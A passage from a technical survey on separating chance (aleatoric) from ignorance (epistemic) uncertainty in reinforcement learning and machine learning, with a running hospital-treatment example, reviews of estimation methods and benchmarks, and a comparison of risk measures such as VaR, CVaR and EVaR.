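Entropy measures uncertainty without using distances between outcomes. For an outcome Y with probabilities P(y), it is H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y), in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. It splits in a similar way:

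H(Y) = E[H(Y | M)] + I(Y; M)

The first term is the average entropy given the model. The second is the mutual information between outcome and model, which is the amount that seeing the outcome would, on average, reduce uncertainty about the model. For the number of harms in ten uses, the two splits are:

| | Chance | Ignorance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance, KNOWN | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Variance, UNKNOWN | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
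| Entropy in bits, KNOWN | 1.84 | 0 | 1.84 |
| Entropy in bits, UNKNOWN | 1.17 | 0.75 | 1.92 |

Ignorance doubles the variance but barely changes the total entropy. For entropy, one harm and nine harms are just different outcomes, so it would be the same if each harm lowered the return by 8,000 instead of 8. The mutual information in this example can't exceed 1 bit, however many patients there are, because there is only one yes-or-no fact the hospital doesn't know.

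Variance has a different weakness: it misses ignorance when the models agree on the expected return. Suppose two models are equally likely. One gives a return of exactly 0, and the other gives +10 or −10 on a fair coin toss. Both have an expected return of 0, so the variance split assigns 50 to chance and 0 to ignorance. But the mutual information between the model and the return is 1 bit, because the return always reveals which model is true.

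Returns with the same variance can also differ in their tails. Any posterior for p with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1 gives the same split of 0.8 + 1.0. One such posterior assigns probability 0.8 to p = 0.05 and 0.2 to p = 0.3. The probability of six or more harms is then 0.95%, compared with 0.32% in the UNKNOWN version. A designer who worries about the worst outcomes therefore has to look at the whole distribution as well as the split.

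### Counting transitions

In an MDP with a finite number of states, the usual posterior for unknown transition probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution. For each state and action, every possible next state starts with a weight, and each observed transition adds 1 to the weight of the state it led to. If the weights add up to A and next state k has weight aₖ, the estimated probability of k is mₖ = aₖ/A, and the variance of k's probability across models is mₖ(1 − mₖ)/(A + 1). *EUBRL* (2025) adds these variances over the next states to measure ignorance about a transition, and proves that after n observations the sum falls at least as fast as 1/n and no faster than 1/n².

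If the hospital starts with a weight of 0.8 for harm and 7.2 for no harm, p has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1, so the split for ten patients is again 0.8 from chance and 1.0 from ignorance. After ten patients and one harm, the split for the next ten is 0.85 + 0.47. After 100 patients and ten harms, it is 0.89 + 0.08, which is close to the KNOWN version.

Valdettaro and Faisal (2024), in *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation*, extend this to the return of a whole policy. They draw many models from the Dirichlet posterior. For each one, they solve two sets of linear equations, where P(s′ | s) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy:

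V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′)

σ²(s) = γ² Var[V(s′)] + γ² Σ P(s′ | s) σ²(s′)

The first equation gives V, the expected return from each state. The second, which Matthew Sobel published in 1982, gives σ², the variance of that return. It adds the variance in the value of the next state to the average variance of the return from that state onward. The average of σ² over the sampled models estimates the variance due to chance (aleatoric), and the variance of V across those models estimates the variance due to ignorance (epistemic).

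Solving the equations exactly avoids long simulations. Valdettaro and Faisal calculate that each simulated run would need about 100,000 steps in one of their settings, where γ = 0.999. But the computation their method requires grows with the cube of the number of states, so it suits problems with at most around a thousand states.

Valdettaro and Faisal applied it to intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, grouped into 752 states and 25 treatments. With a prior that treated all next states alike, the model gave an implausibly high value to a treatment that had been tried only a few times and had always gone wrong, because the prior still gave a lot of probability to good outcomes nobody had observed. They then restricted the possible next states to death and those seen in the data, which made the model more pessimistic. When data are scarce, both parts of the split can depend heavily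 on such choices.

### How ignorance spreads through later states

Ignorance about one transition also makes the values of all earlier states uncertain. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, introduced an equation that passes this uncertainty backwards, much as the ordinary Bellman equation does with values. A later version has the form

W(s) = γ² w(s) + γ² Σ p̄(s′ | s) W(s′)

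where p̄ is the average transition probability over the candidate models. The local term w(s) is the variance, across models, of the average value of the next state, with each next state's value fixed at its mean over models. If the only doubt is which of two equally good states comes next, w(s) is zero.

The equation adds variances, not standard deviations. O'Donoghue and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a choice between a single uncertain reward and a chain of H smaller, independent rewards whose variances add up to the same total. Many earlier methods gave each uncertain step an exploration bonus proportional to its standard deviation. Along the chain, those bonuses add up to √H times the standard deviation of the chain's total reward, so a program would spend far too long exploring the chain.

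W is still an upper bound on the variance of the value across models. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) gives an equation whose solution is the exact variance. To see why the two differ, suppose a state leads to one of two next states with equal probability, and their values are independent across models, each with the same mean and a variance of 1. Without discounting, W is the average of the two variances, which is 1. But the value of the first state is the average of the two values, which has a variance of ½ because the errors partly cancel.

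Luis and colleagues correct for this by replacing w(s) with

u(s) = Var[V̄(s′)] − E[Var(V(s′) | M)]

Here V̄ is the mean value over models, the first variance uses the average transition probabilities, and the second uses each model's own probabilities and values. In the small case, the local uncertainty u is 0 − ½ = −½, so it can be negative. Adding the average later variance of 1 gives the correct ½. In an example from Luis and colleagues, the older equation gives a variance of 21.3 when the true value is 15.7, an overestimate of about 36%.

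Their result assumes that the unknown transition probabilities are independent across states and actions, and that a run never returns to the same state. The treatment problem violates the first assumption because every patient shares the same p. Ignorance of p gives the expected return from each patient a variance of 0.64. Adding the variances for ten patients gives 6.4, but the correct variance for their total expected return is 64. Adding the standard deviations works here, since ten times 0.8 is 8, and 8² is 64. A designer therefore needs to check which unknowns the states share before using either rule.

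### Ensembles of models and value functions

Exact posteriors are impractical to compute for large neural networks, so researchers usually train several networks with different random starting weights or data and treat each one as a draw from the posterior. The networks in this ensemble can be models of the environment or critics, which predict the return of an action.

Luis and colleagues train both an ensemble of models and an ensemble of critics. Each critic learns from simulated runs of a different model, so disagreement between critics reflects disagreement between models. Their estimates of w were often only around 0.001, which made it hard to train another network on them. They therefore replaced w with the variance of the critics' predictions, which is less exact but gives a stronger signal.

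Training critics without models takes less computation, but agreement between the critics may then be misleading. A critic usually learns from targets that include its own or other critics' predictions of later returns. If all the critics share the same targets, their predictions can converge even where data are scarce. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) reports a variance of about 10⁻⁷ between such critics, and its method estimates ignorance from visit counts instead. Valdettaro and Faisal found a similar problem in an earlier ensemble method by Festor and colleagues. By the end of training, its estimates of ignorance were always low, even with only 25 observed transitions in an environment that had 80 to learn about.

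Disagreement also can't reveal an error that all members share. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes a definition that would include such errors. If T is the random learning target and Q is the current estimate,

E[(T − Q)²] = Var(T) + (Q − E[T])²

The first term is chance, and the second is the squared error of the estimate. Nobody knows E[T] exactly, so the program has to estimate the error too.

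### Learned return distributions

Distributional reinforcement learning trains a network to predict the whole distribution of the return, often as a list of quantiles, such as the returns that 10%, 20% and 30% of outcomes fall below. Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020) showed in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that ignorance can inflate the variance of these quantiles, a seemingly natural measure of chance. Suppose an action always returns exactly 5, but the network has seen little data and each predicted quantile has its own random error. The predictions then differ, so their variance is positive even though chance plays no part.

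To remove this effect, Clements and colleagues treat the network's weights θ as uncertain. If yᵢ is the network's prediction of quantile i, they define

epistemic variance = Eᵢ[Var_θ(yᵢ)]

aleatoric variance = Varᵢ(E_θ[yᵢ])

The aleatoric formula averages each quantile over many networks before measuring the spread, so that random errors cancel. The naive method measures the spread within one network without averaging first. On average, its estimate exceeds the aleatoric variance by Eᵢ[Var_θ(yᵢ − ȳ)], where ȳ is the mean of that network's quantiles.

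Averaging over many networks is expensive, so they estimate both quantities from two networks, A and B, drawn independently from the posterior:

epistemic variance ≈ ½ Eᵢ[(yᵢ(A) − yᵢ(B))²]

aleatoric variance ≈ Covᵢ(yᵢ(A), yᵢ(B))

The covariance keeps only the spread the two networks share. Clements and colleagues prove that both estimates are correct on average. In a small test with a windy cliff, a cautious program that used the naive variance overestimated chance and fell more often during training than one that used the covariance. But the epistemic estimate will probably be too low if both networks overestimate all the quantiles. When the networks learn from predicted later returns, the method captures only ignorance about the next step's target, not the whole return.

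The naive variance is biased only under Clements and colleagues' definition. In the UNKNOWN version, suppose one network has learned the exact distribution of harms for p = 0 and another has learned it for p = 0.2. Averaging their quantiles halves every quantile of the second distribution, which reduces its variance from 1.6 to 0.4. Under the definition, chance therefore accounts for 0.4 of the total variance and ignorance for 1.4. The average naive variance is 0.8, which equals the aleatoric part under the law of total variance.

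The difference of 0.4 reflects ignorance about how variable the harms are. Clements and colleagues count it as ignorance, while the law of total variance includes it in chance. The law of total variance is the better guide if the networks represent serious rival models, because 0.8 is then the variance that would remain on average once the hospital knew p. If the networks differ mainly because of training noise, Clements and colleagues' definition makes more sense, because the spread inside each network may be an artefact.

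### Current practice

Current methods combine these ideas, most of which date from before 2025. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) reports that current methods that train a critic alongside a policy use ensembles of critics to measure ignorance. Researchers now often make each critic predict a whole distribution of returns, so that disagreement between critics measures ignorance and the spread of each critic's distribution measures chance.

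Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, does this for electricity networks. The measure of ignorance is the average squared Wasserstein distance between each critic's predicted distribution and a central one. For returns, this is the average squared gap between matching quantiles, so it agrees with the epistemic variance of Clements and colleagues. For chance, Zhang uses the average variance within the critics, as in the law of total variance. In the UNKNOWN version, the three approaches would give:

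| Harms in ten uses | Chance | Ignorance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of total variance | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Clements and colleagues | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Zhang | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

Zhang's two numbers add up to more than the total variance because both include the ignorance about variability. This does little harm if each number is used for a separate purpose, and Zhang uses only the ignorance score to decide when a conservative controller should take over. But it would mislead anyone using the numbers to estimate what share of the risk more data could remove. Zhang's training method also rewards the critics for giving different estimates of the mean return, so the size of the ignorance score depends partly on how strong the designer makes that reward.

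Other current methods use different measures. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) also measures ignorance by disagreement between predicted distributions, but it measures chance by the variance in the lower tail of the return. That suits a driver who cares mainly about bad outcomes, though the two numbers are no longer parts of one total. Özalp's own method uses a single critic and models only the chance in the next step.

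A basic check on any measure of ignorance is whether it falls as data accumulate. *SEVI* (2026) applied this check to a safety critic for a USB insertion task, trained on 10%, 50% and 100% of 200 recorded runs. The critic's estimated ignorance on 50 other runs fell with each increase in training data. Estimates of chance need checking too. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) audited programs that had learned return distributions for simple video games. Simulations refuted 40–95% of the strongest differences in risk that the programs had predicted between actions.

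## Checking whether the separation can be trusted

The hospital's split of 0.8 from chance and 1.0 from ignorance is exact because the hospital has only two models to consider and knows how likely each one is. Few real problems meet these conditions. Critics object that chance and ignorance have no fixed boundary, and experiments with neural networks show that an estimate of one often changes when the other does.

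### What counts as reducible

Under Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition, the label of an uncertainty can change when a new kind of data becomes available. Suppose that in the KNOWN version, the treatment harms exactly the 10% of patients who carry a certain gene variant. Without a genetic test, each patient's result is a matter of chance, and results from a million other patients wouldn't help predict it. With a test, the hospital can treat only patients without the variant, which raises its expected return for ten patients from 2 to 9.

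The label also depends on whose knowledge it describes. In the UNKNOWN version, a manufacturer that has run a large trial may know whether p is 0 or 0.2, even though the hospital doesn't.

The separation between chance and ignorance also depends on the type of model. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a program that fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. Its predictions stay uncertain however much data it gets. Some researchers call the remaining uncertainty aleatoric because no amount of data would remove it from a straight-line model, while others call it epistemic because a curved model would remove it. People who attribute the error to chance may stop looking for a better model.

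### When definitions disagree

In another example from Kirchhof and colleagues, a program has to predict a yes-or-no outcome. After training, only two models remain, one that gives "yes" a probability of 0 and one that gives it a probability of 1. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between the remaining models, it is at its maximum, because the two make opposite predictions. If it means how many models still fit the data, it is close to zero, because only two are left out of infinitely many. A third definition uses the distance from the training data, so it can't be applied without knowing what data the program has seen near this input.

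The first two definitions can rank the same two situations in opposite orders. If p is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the mutual information between model and outcome is 1 bit. If p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the mutual information is only 0.28 bits, although ignorance measured by the number of remaining models is greatest in this case.

Both definitions describe something useful, but one number can't express both. When only two models remain and they make opposite predictions, the next prediction is no better than a guess, yet a single observation will be enough to decide between them.

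Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more than two quantities. "Aleatoric" can refer to the randomness in the process that produced the training data, the randomness in the test data, or the uncertainty that would remain in a model's predictions after infinite data. These can all differ if the model is wrong. "Epistemic" can refer to uncertainty about the model's parameters or to the amount by which infinite data would reduce uncertainty about its predictions. These also differ, because many parameter values can give the same predictions.

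The usual entropy split uses the model's present beliefs to estimate how much uncertainty infinite data would remove, and this estimate can be wrong. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested it on a fair coin, for which they could calculate everything exactly. Someone who starts by thinking that every bias is equally likely, and then sees one head, puts the chance of another head at 2/3. This prediction has an entropy of 0.92 bits, which the split divides into 0.72 for chance and 0.20 for ignorance. But the coin is fair, so infinite data would bring the entropy to 1 bit, an increase of 0.08 bits rather than the estimated decrease of 0.20.

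If the biases of many coins really were spread evenly, such estimates would be right on average, but they could still be far off for any one coin. The hospital's estimate of 0.8 for the variance due to chance has the same problem, because it is an average of 0 and 1.6 and so is wrong whatever p is. In the coin experiment, the errors in the split were largest when there were few tosses and shrank as the number grew.

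### Measuring uncertainty by its cost to a decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose to start from a decision instead. Let z be the unknown fact, ℓ(a, z) the loss from taking action a when z is true, and pₙ the beliefs about z after n observations. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best action under those beliefs:

h(pₙ) = minₐ E[ℓ(a, z)]

If the action is to guess a number and the loss is the squared error, h is the variance. If the action is to state probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true outcome, h is the entropy. The decision therefore determines whether to use variance or entropy.

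The reducible part is the expected fall in this loss from m further observations under a stated way of gathering data, π:

EUR(π, m) = h(pₙ) − E[h(pₙ₊ₘ)]

Here EUR stands for expected uncertainty reduction, and the last term averages over all the data that π could produce.

In the treatment problem, suppose the hospital must decide in advance whether to treat all ten patients or none. Let its loss be the expected return it misses because it doesn't know p. Treating everyone has a loss of 0 if p = 0 and 6 if p = 0.2, so its expected loss in the UNKNOWN version is 3. Treating no one has an expected loss of 5. The hospital's uncertainty is the smaller of the two expected losses, 3. In the KNOWN version it is 0, however much the results vary.

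Suppose the hospital can first read the records of m patients treated elsewhere. If any of them was harmed, p must be 0.2, and the hospital treats no one. If none was harmed, it treats everyone, which is a mistake only if p = 0.2 and all m patients escaped harm by chance. The expected loss falls from 3 to 3 × 0.8ᵐ, so five records reduce it by about 2.0 and ten by about 2.7. Records that leave out side effects don't reduce the loss, even if there are thousands of them.

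The measure also depends on the stakes. If a harm had a value of −4 instead of −8, treating a patient would be worth 0.2 on average even if p = 0.2. A hospital that maximises expected return would then treat everyone for either value of p, so learning p would be worth nothing to it. Ignorance of p would still account for 1.0 of the total variance of 1.8 in the number of harms.

This approach requires someone to specify the loss, which is often the hardest part of a high-stakes decision. It also relies on the model's predictions of what new data would show. If the hospital has never considered that p could be 0.5, its calculation will understate the value of the records. Bickford Smith and colleagues accept that such estimates are approximate. They recommend estimating the effect of a limited amount of new data, since nobody has infinite data, and they insist on testing predictions against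 outside evidence.

### How closely the two estimates move together

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested whether uncertainty estimates for image classifiers separate chance from ignorance in practice. They used ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten. For each of twelve methods, they applied the entropy split to every test image and calculated the rank correlation between the two parts. The correlation is 1 if both parts rank the images the same way and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

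On ImageNet the correlations between the estimates of ignorance and chance ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, and on CIFAR-10 they were at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods. Kirchhof and colleagues summarise the range as 0.8 to 0.999. An image with a high estimate of ignorance nearly always had a high estimate of chance too, so the second estimate added little information.

Some correlation is expected because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet, so a classifier also has less experience of them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45. However, they calculated that limit by comparing human disagreement about the labels with the models' own epistemic estimates, and errors in those estimates could have made the limit too low.

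They got a correlation of only 0.15 by using a separate method for each kind of uncertainty. They estimated chance with an ordinary classifier's entropy and ignorance with a measure of distance from the training data. The distance measure was also the best at recognising corrupted images. But it was the only method trained on corruptions of the same severity as those in the test, and it lost its advantage when the corruption was one level stronger.

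de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object that correlation is the wrong test. If chance and ignorance really do occur together in the data, accurate estimates of them must be correlated. They tested instead how the estimates respond when the experimenter changes one kind of uncertainty at a time. Training on less data should raise only the epistemic estimate, and randomly changing some of the training labels should raise only the aleatoric one. For an ensemble of networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, they measured how strongly each estimate followed the loss of accuracy from each change (the table ignores the signs of the correlations):

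| | Less training data | More label noise |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic estimate | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Aleatoric estimate | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The epistemic estimate passed both tests, but the aleatoric estimate failed one because it also changed with the amount of data. So a program could have used this ensemble to decide where more data would help, but not to estimate how much risk would remain after collecting it.

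The result did not carry over to pretrained networks. When de Jong and colleagues adapted three copies of one pretrained network to CIFAR-10, both estimates responded strongly to both changes. The epistemic estimates were also very small, probably because networks with the same starting weights make similar predictions. This failure matters in practice because many developers adapt pretrained networks to save time and data.

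Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, comparing estimates with the true uncertainty. They took the inputs from 13 real datasets and generated the outputs themselves, so that they could calculate the correct posterior. Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for ignorance and from 0.42 to 0.86 for chance.

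In these data, true ignorance (measured as the variance of the correct posterior) and true chance had an average correlation of 0.42. Most methods' estimates of the two were only slightly more correlated than this, and some were less correlated. Mixing of the two was therefore a milder problem than Mucsányi and colleagues had suggested, at least for these regression tasks. But a method with little excess correlation could still be inaccurate. Most methods also missed prediction errors caused by a bad fit rather than a lack of data.

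Other recent results are mixed. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports rank correlations of up to 0.91 between estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty, even though its models estimate them with different methods. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) warns that epistemic estimates can vanish as networks grow, which leaves the estimate of total uncertainty almost equal to the estimate of chance.

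In contrast, *HybridFlow* (2025) achieved the lowest or nearly the lowest correlation between the two uncertainty estimates among three methods on three regression datasets. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one part of a network to predict errors that more training could remove, and another to learn where human labels remain ambiguous. This greatly reduced the correlation on five benchmarks without making the predictions worse. The method needs data that show where people disagree, which a hospital with one result per patient wouldn't have.

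### Tests inside reinforcement learning

A program that learns by trial and error chooses much of its own data, so results for image classifiers may not apply to it. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) sets out four requirements for such programs. Epistemic uncertainty should fall during training and be higher in environments very different from the training environment. A program that explores according to its epistemic uncertainty should learn faster, and cope better with changed environments, than one that explores according to its aleatoric uncertainty.

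In one study, researchers added four methods of estimating uncertainty to a standard learning program and trained it on three simple control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a jointed arm and landing a spacecraft. Only the evidential network, which estimates how much training data lies near each state, gave estimates of epistemic uncertainty that fell during training. Estimates from the other three methods rose or failed to settle. Those methods included an ensemble and dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random and measures how much its predictions change.

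To test how well each method recognises unfamiliar states, Charpentier and colleagues replaced the program's observations with random noise. The ensemble and dropout were poor at recognising even this. The evidential network did well, and so did deep kernel learning, which measures similarity to earlier data but doesn't separate ignorance from chance.

Yet all three methods that produce separate estimates led to better actions when the program used the estimate of ignorance. For each action, the program drew one plausible prediction of the return, then took the action with the highest draw. Draws that reflected ignorance led to faster learning and higher rewards in changed environments than draws that reflected chance, even for the ensemble and dropout, which had failed the other two tests. Chance was a weak baseline, because a program that follows it keeps returning to actions with noisy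 results, from which it has little to learn. Still, the comparison shows that an estimate of ignorance can be good enough to guide exploration even when it is too poor to serve as an alarm.

### A sharp distinction within a stated problem

Defenders of the distinction between chance and ignorance can accept most of the conceptual objections. No boundary between the two holds for every model and observer, but there can be an exact one once somebody has stated the model, the data that could become available and the decision. Everyone who accepts the UNKNOWN version and its probabilities must split the variance of the return in the same way. If a genetic test becomes available, the split changes because the problem has changed.

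Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen defend the categories on such practical grounds. Bickford Smith and colleagues would prefer to drop the two words, but they still divide uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts after stating the loss, the learning method and the source of data. Much of this dispute is therefore about vocabulary. Kirchhof and colleagues also accept that separate numbers have been useful in structured tasks such as classification. Their criticism mainly concerns chatbots, which can ask a user for missing information.

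A rough estimate can also be enough for a good decision. Suppose the five patient records cost the hospital 1. They are worth buying if the probability that p = 0.2 is between about 0.25 and 0.75, so the hospital doesn't need to know whether that probability is 0.4 or 0.6.

The entropy split is useful in a similar way. In experiments where a program chooses which examples people should label, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that choosing by estimated ignorance worked better than choosing by total entropy, even though total entropy was usually closer to the amount of uncertainty that data would remove in the long run. They attribute this to the fact that the estimate of ignorance better predicts how much the model will learn from the next few examples, which is what matters for this choice.

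This defence works best for small models with explicit assumptions. Nobody can list the candidate models that a large neural network represents, so its estimates need testing.

### Four checks on the estimates

The epistemic estimate should fall as data grow, as it did for the safety critic in *SEVI*. The training sets should cover a wide range of sizes, such as the steps from 1% to 100% that de Jong and colleagues used. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017), Kendall and Gal reported that epistemic uncertainty fell with more data while aleatoric uncertainty stayed about the same. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) describes this pattern as broadly right, with some blatant counter-examples. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024), the estimate from an ensemble of ten networks rose with the amount of data until the training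 set reached about a thousand images. Tests on large training sets alone would miss this failure, which occurs where ignorance is greatest.

A correct estimate of ignorance can also rise after a surprise. If a hospital is 90% sure that p = 0.05 and assigns the remaining 10% to p = 0.2, observing one harm more than doubles the variance of p. It is therefore best to repeat the check on several random subsets and compare the averages.

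The estimate should also rise on unfamiliar inputs, but how well a method does on this test depends on the inputs chosen. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines and tested whether their epistemic estimates were higher for red ones. Red wines differ so much in their chemistry that most methods did well, as did a simple measure of distance from the training data. They then selected red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. The two methods that had tracked true ignorance best now scored 0.53 and 0.55, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, while an ensemble scored 0.67. A hospital should therefore test several kinds of unfamiliar case, such as patients of a new age group and patients with an unusual combination of ordinary features.

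Adding noise to the data should leave the epistemic estimate roughly unchanged. De Jong and colleagues tested this by randomly replacing the labels of a growing share of training images. The epistemic estimate stayed fairly steady with the entropy split, but both the epistemic and aleatoric estimates rose with another common method, which assumes that a network's raw scores follow a bell curve. Some rise in the epistemic estimate is legitimate, because noisier data contain less information. The variance of an average of n measurements is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise, so doubling σ² doubles the remaining ignorance unless n doubles too. The check is therefore fairer if the amount of data grows with the noise.

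Finally, one can check whether using the estimate changes any decisions. *Robustness of Decision Insights Under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications* (2013), from the US government laboratory PNNL, does this for nuclear safety. It examines whether a safety study's conclusions hold when analysts move an uncertainty from one category to the other. For a learned policy, one can replace the epistemic estimate with total uncertainty and compare the actions and their results. If nothing changes, errors in the separation are harmless, but the separation is also not worth the effort. Separating the two can even make results worse. When Mucsányi and colleagues tested methods on corrupted images, one type of ensemble did better than an ordinary network if they used the most suitable summary of the ensemble's predictions, but lost that advantage if they used the epistemic part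 of the entropy split.

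## Choosing a measure of risk when the chances are known

When a hospital knows that p = 0.1, its only remaining uncertainty is due to chance, but it still has to rank plans whose returns vary. For ten patients, treatment is the better choice by expected return only if a unit of loss counts for less than 1.88 units of gain. Anyone who finds that margin too narrow needs a risk measure, a rule that turns the whole distribution of returns into one number. The common measures give widely different assessments of the treatment programme.

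### Six measures and what they give for ten patients

Let G be the total return of a plan. Throughout, a higher value is better and α is the worst share of outcomes.

- Variance penalty: E[G] − λ Var(G)
- Value at risk: VaR_α(G) = the largest t such that P(G ≥ t) ≥ 1 − α
- Conditional value at risk: CVaR_α(G) = max over z of { z − (1/α) E[max(z − G, 0)] }
- Entropic risk measure: ERM_β(G) = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βG)]
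- Entropic value at risk: EVaR_α(G) = the highest value, over all β > 0, of ERM_β(G) + (1/β) log α
- Worst case: the lowest return that has a positive probability

If the hospital treats ten patients regardless of results, these are the values:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean | 2 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.05 | −0.9 |
| Entropic, β = 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Entropic, β = 0.1 | −1.6 |
| VaR, α = 10% | −6 |
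| CVaR, α = 10% | −12.8 |
| EVaR, α = 10% | −18.2 |
| Worst case | −70 |

Treating nobody is worth 0 on every measure, so only the mean and the milder entropic measure favour treatment.

VaR is −6, the return with two harms, because the chance of three or more harms is 7% and the chance of two or more is 26%. CVaR is the average return over the whole worst tenth, which contains every result with three or more harms (7.0 percentage points) and enough results with two harms to fill the remaining 3.0. These results average 2.85 harms, so CVaR is −12.8.

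CVaR is often described as the average return below VaR, but Petrik warns that this is wrong for discrete returns. Here it would give −8.6 if results equal to VaR count and −15.7 if they don't. The formula with z avoids the problem. With z = −6, the average shortfall below z is 0.678, so CVaR is −6 − 0.678/0.1 = −12.8. The formula comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, which used it to optimise CVaR and calculate VaR at the same time, since the best z is a value at risk. Their *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002) extended the theory to discrete distributions, which matter in practice because analysts often work with a finite list of scenarios.

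The entropic measure is the sure amount that someone with the utility function −exp(−βG) would value as highly as the gamble. As β approaches 0 it becomes the mean, and as β grows without limit it becomes the worst case. For small β, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, give the approximation

ERM_β(G) ≈ E[G] − (β/2) Var(G)

which is exact if G has a normal (Gaussian) distribution. One use of the treatment has mean 0.2 and variance 5.76. The exact and approximate values are:

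| β | Exact value per use | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| 0.1 | −0.16 | −0.09 |

Whether to treat therefore depends on β. The exact value changes sign at β = 0.061 and the approximation at β = 0.069. Between these values, treatment is acceptable under the approximation but not under the exact measure. The approximation is too optimistic because variance doesn't reflect that the deviations from the mean are rare, large losses.

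*Entropic Value-at-Risk* introduced a more recent measure, EVaR, derived from the Chernoff inequality, a standard bound on the probability of extreme results. EVaR is the tightest bound on VaR and CVaR that this inequality gives, so, as Petrik notes, VaR is at least as high as CVaR, and CVaR at least as high as EVaR, at the same α.

The worst-case return of −70 occurs only if all ten patients suffer harm, which has a probability of one in ten billion. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, remark that an autonomous car whose goal was never to crash would never leave the garage.

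### The axioms

In 1999, Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed four conditions that a measure of financial risk should meet, and called a measure that meets them all coherent. They had bank capital in mind. Majumdar and Pavone carry the idea over to robots by imagining an agency that makes each owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs, and asking how a sensible agency would set the deposit. For a measure ρ of returns, the conditions are:

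- Monotonicity: if X is at least as high as Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y). A plan that never does worse can't rank lower.
- Translation invariance: ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c. A guaranteed extra 3 raises the value by exactly 3.
- Superadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≥ ρ(X) + ρ(Y). Combining two risks can't make things worse than the sum of the parts, since one may offset the other. (For costs the inequality is reversed, and its name is subadditivity.)
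- Positive homogeneity: ρ(kX) = kρ(X) for any k ≥ 0. Doubling every gain and loss doubles the value.

| | Monotonicity | Translation invariance | Superadditivity | Positive homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, worst case | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Variance penalty | no | yes | no | no |
| VaR | yes | yes | no | yes |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Entropic | yes | yes | no | no |
| EVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes |

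Petrik classifies the last four measures the same way, as does *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026). Majumdar and Pavone's table lists the variance penalty as also failing translation invariance, but that must be a slip, because adding a constant raises the mean by the same amount and doesn't change the variance.

### When a variance penalty prefers the worse plan

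Failing monotonicity is serious because a worse controller can then score higher. Majumdar and Pavone compare two robot controllers in four equally likely situations. The first earns returns of −1, −2, −3 and −4, and the second earns −2, −2, −3 and −4. The first is better in one situation and equal in the others. With λ = 1, it scores −2.5 − 1.25 = −3.75, while the second scores −2.75 − 0.69 = −3.44. The first scores lower because its better return in one situation raises the variance penalty by more than it raises the average.

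Prashanth and Fu (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search*, likewise object that variance counts unusually large investment gains, as well as losses, as risk.

A small variance penalty can still be safe. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show that with λ = ½, the penalty agrees with a monotone measure as long as no return exceeds its mean by more than 1. Rescaling their argument gives a limit of 1/(2λ) for any λ. The best total for ten patients is 8 above the mean, so λ can be at most 1/16 there, and every other plan in the comparison must also stay within the limit. The rule also can't prefer a dominated plan when returns are normally distributed, because it then equals the entropic measure with β = 2λ.

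### What VaR leaves out

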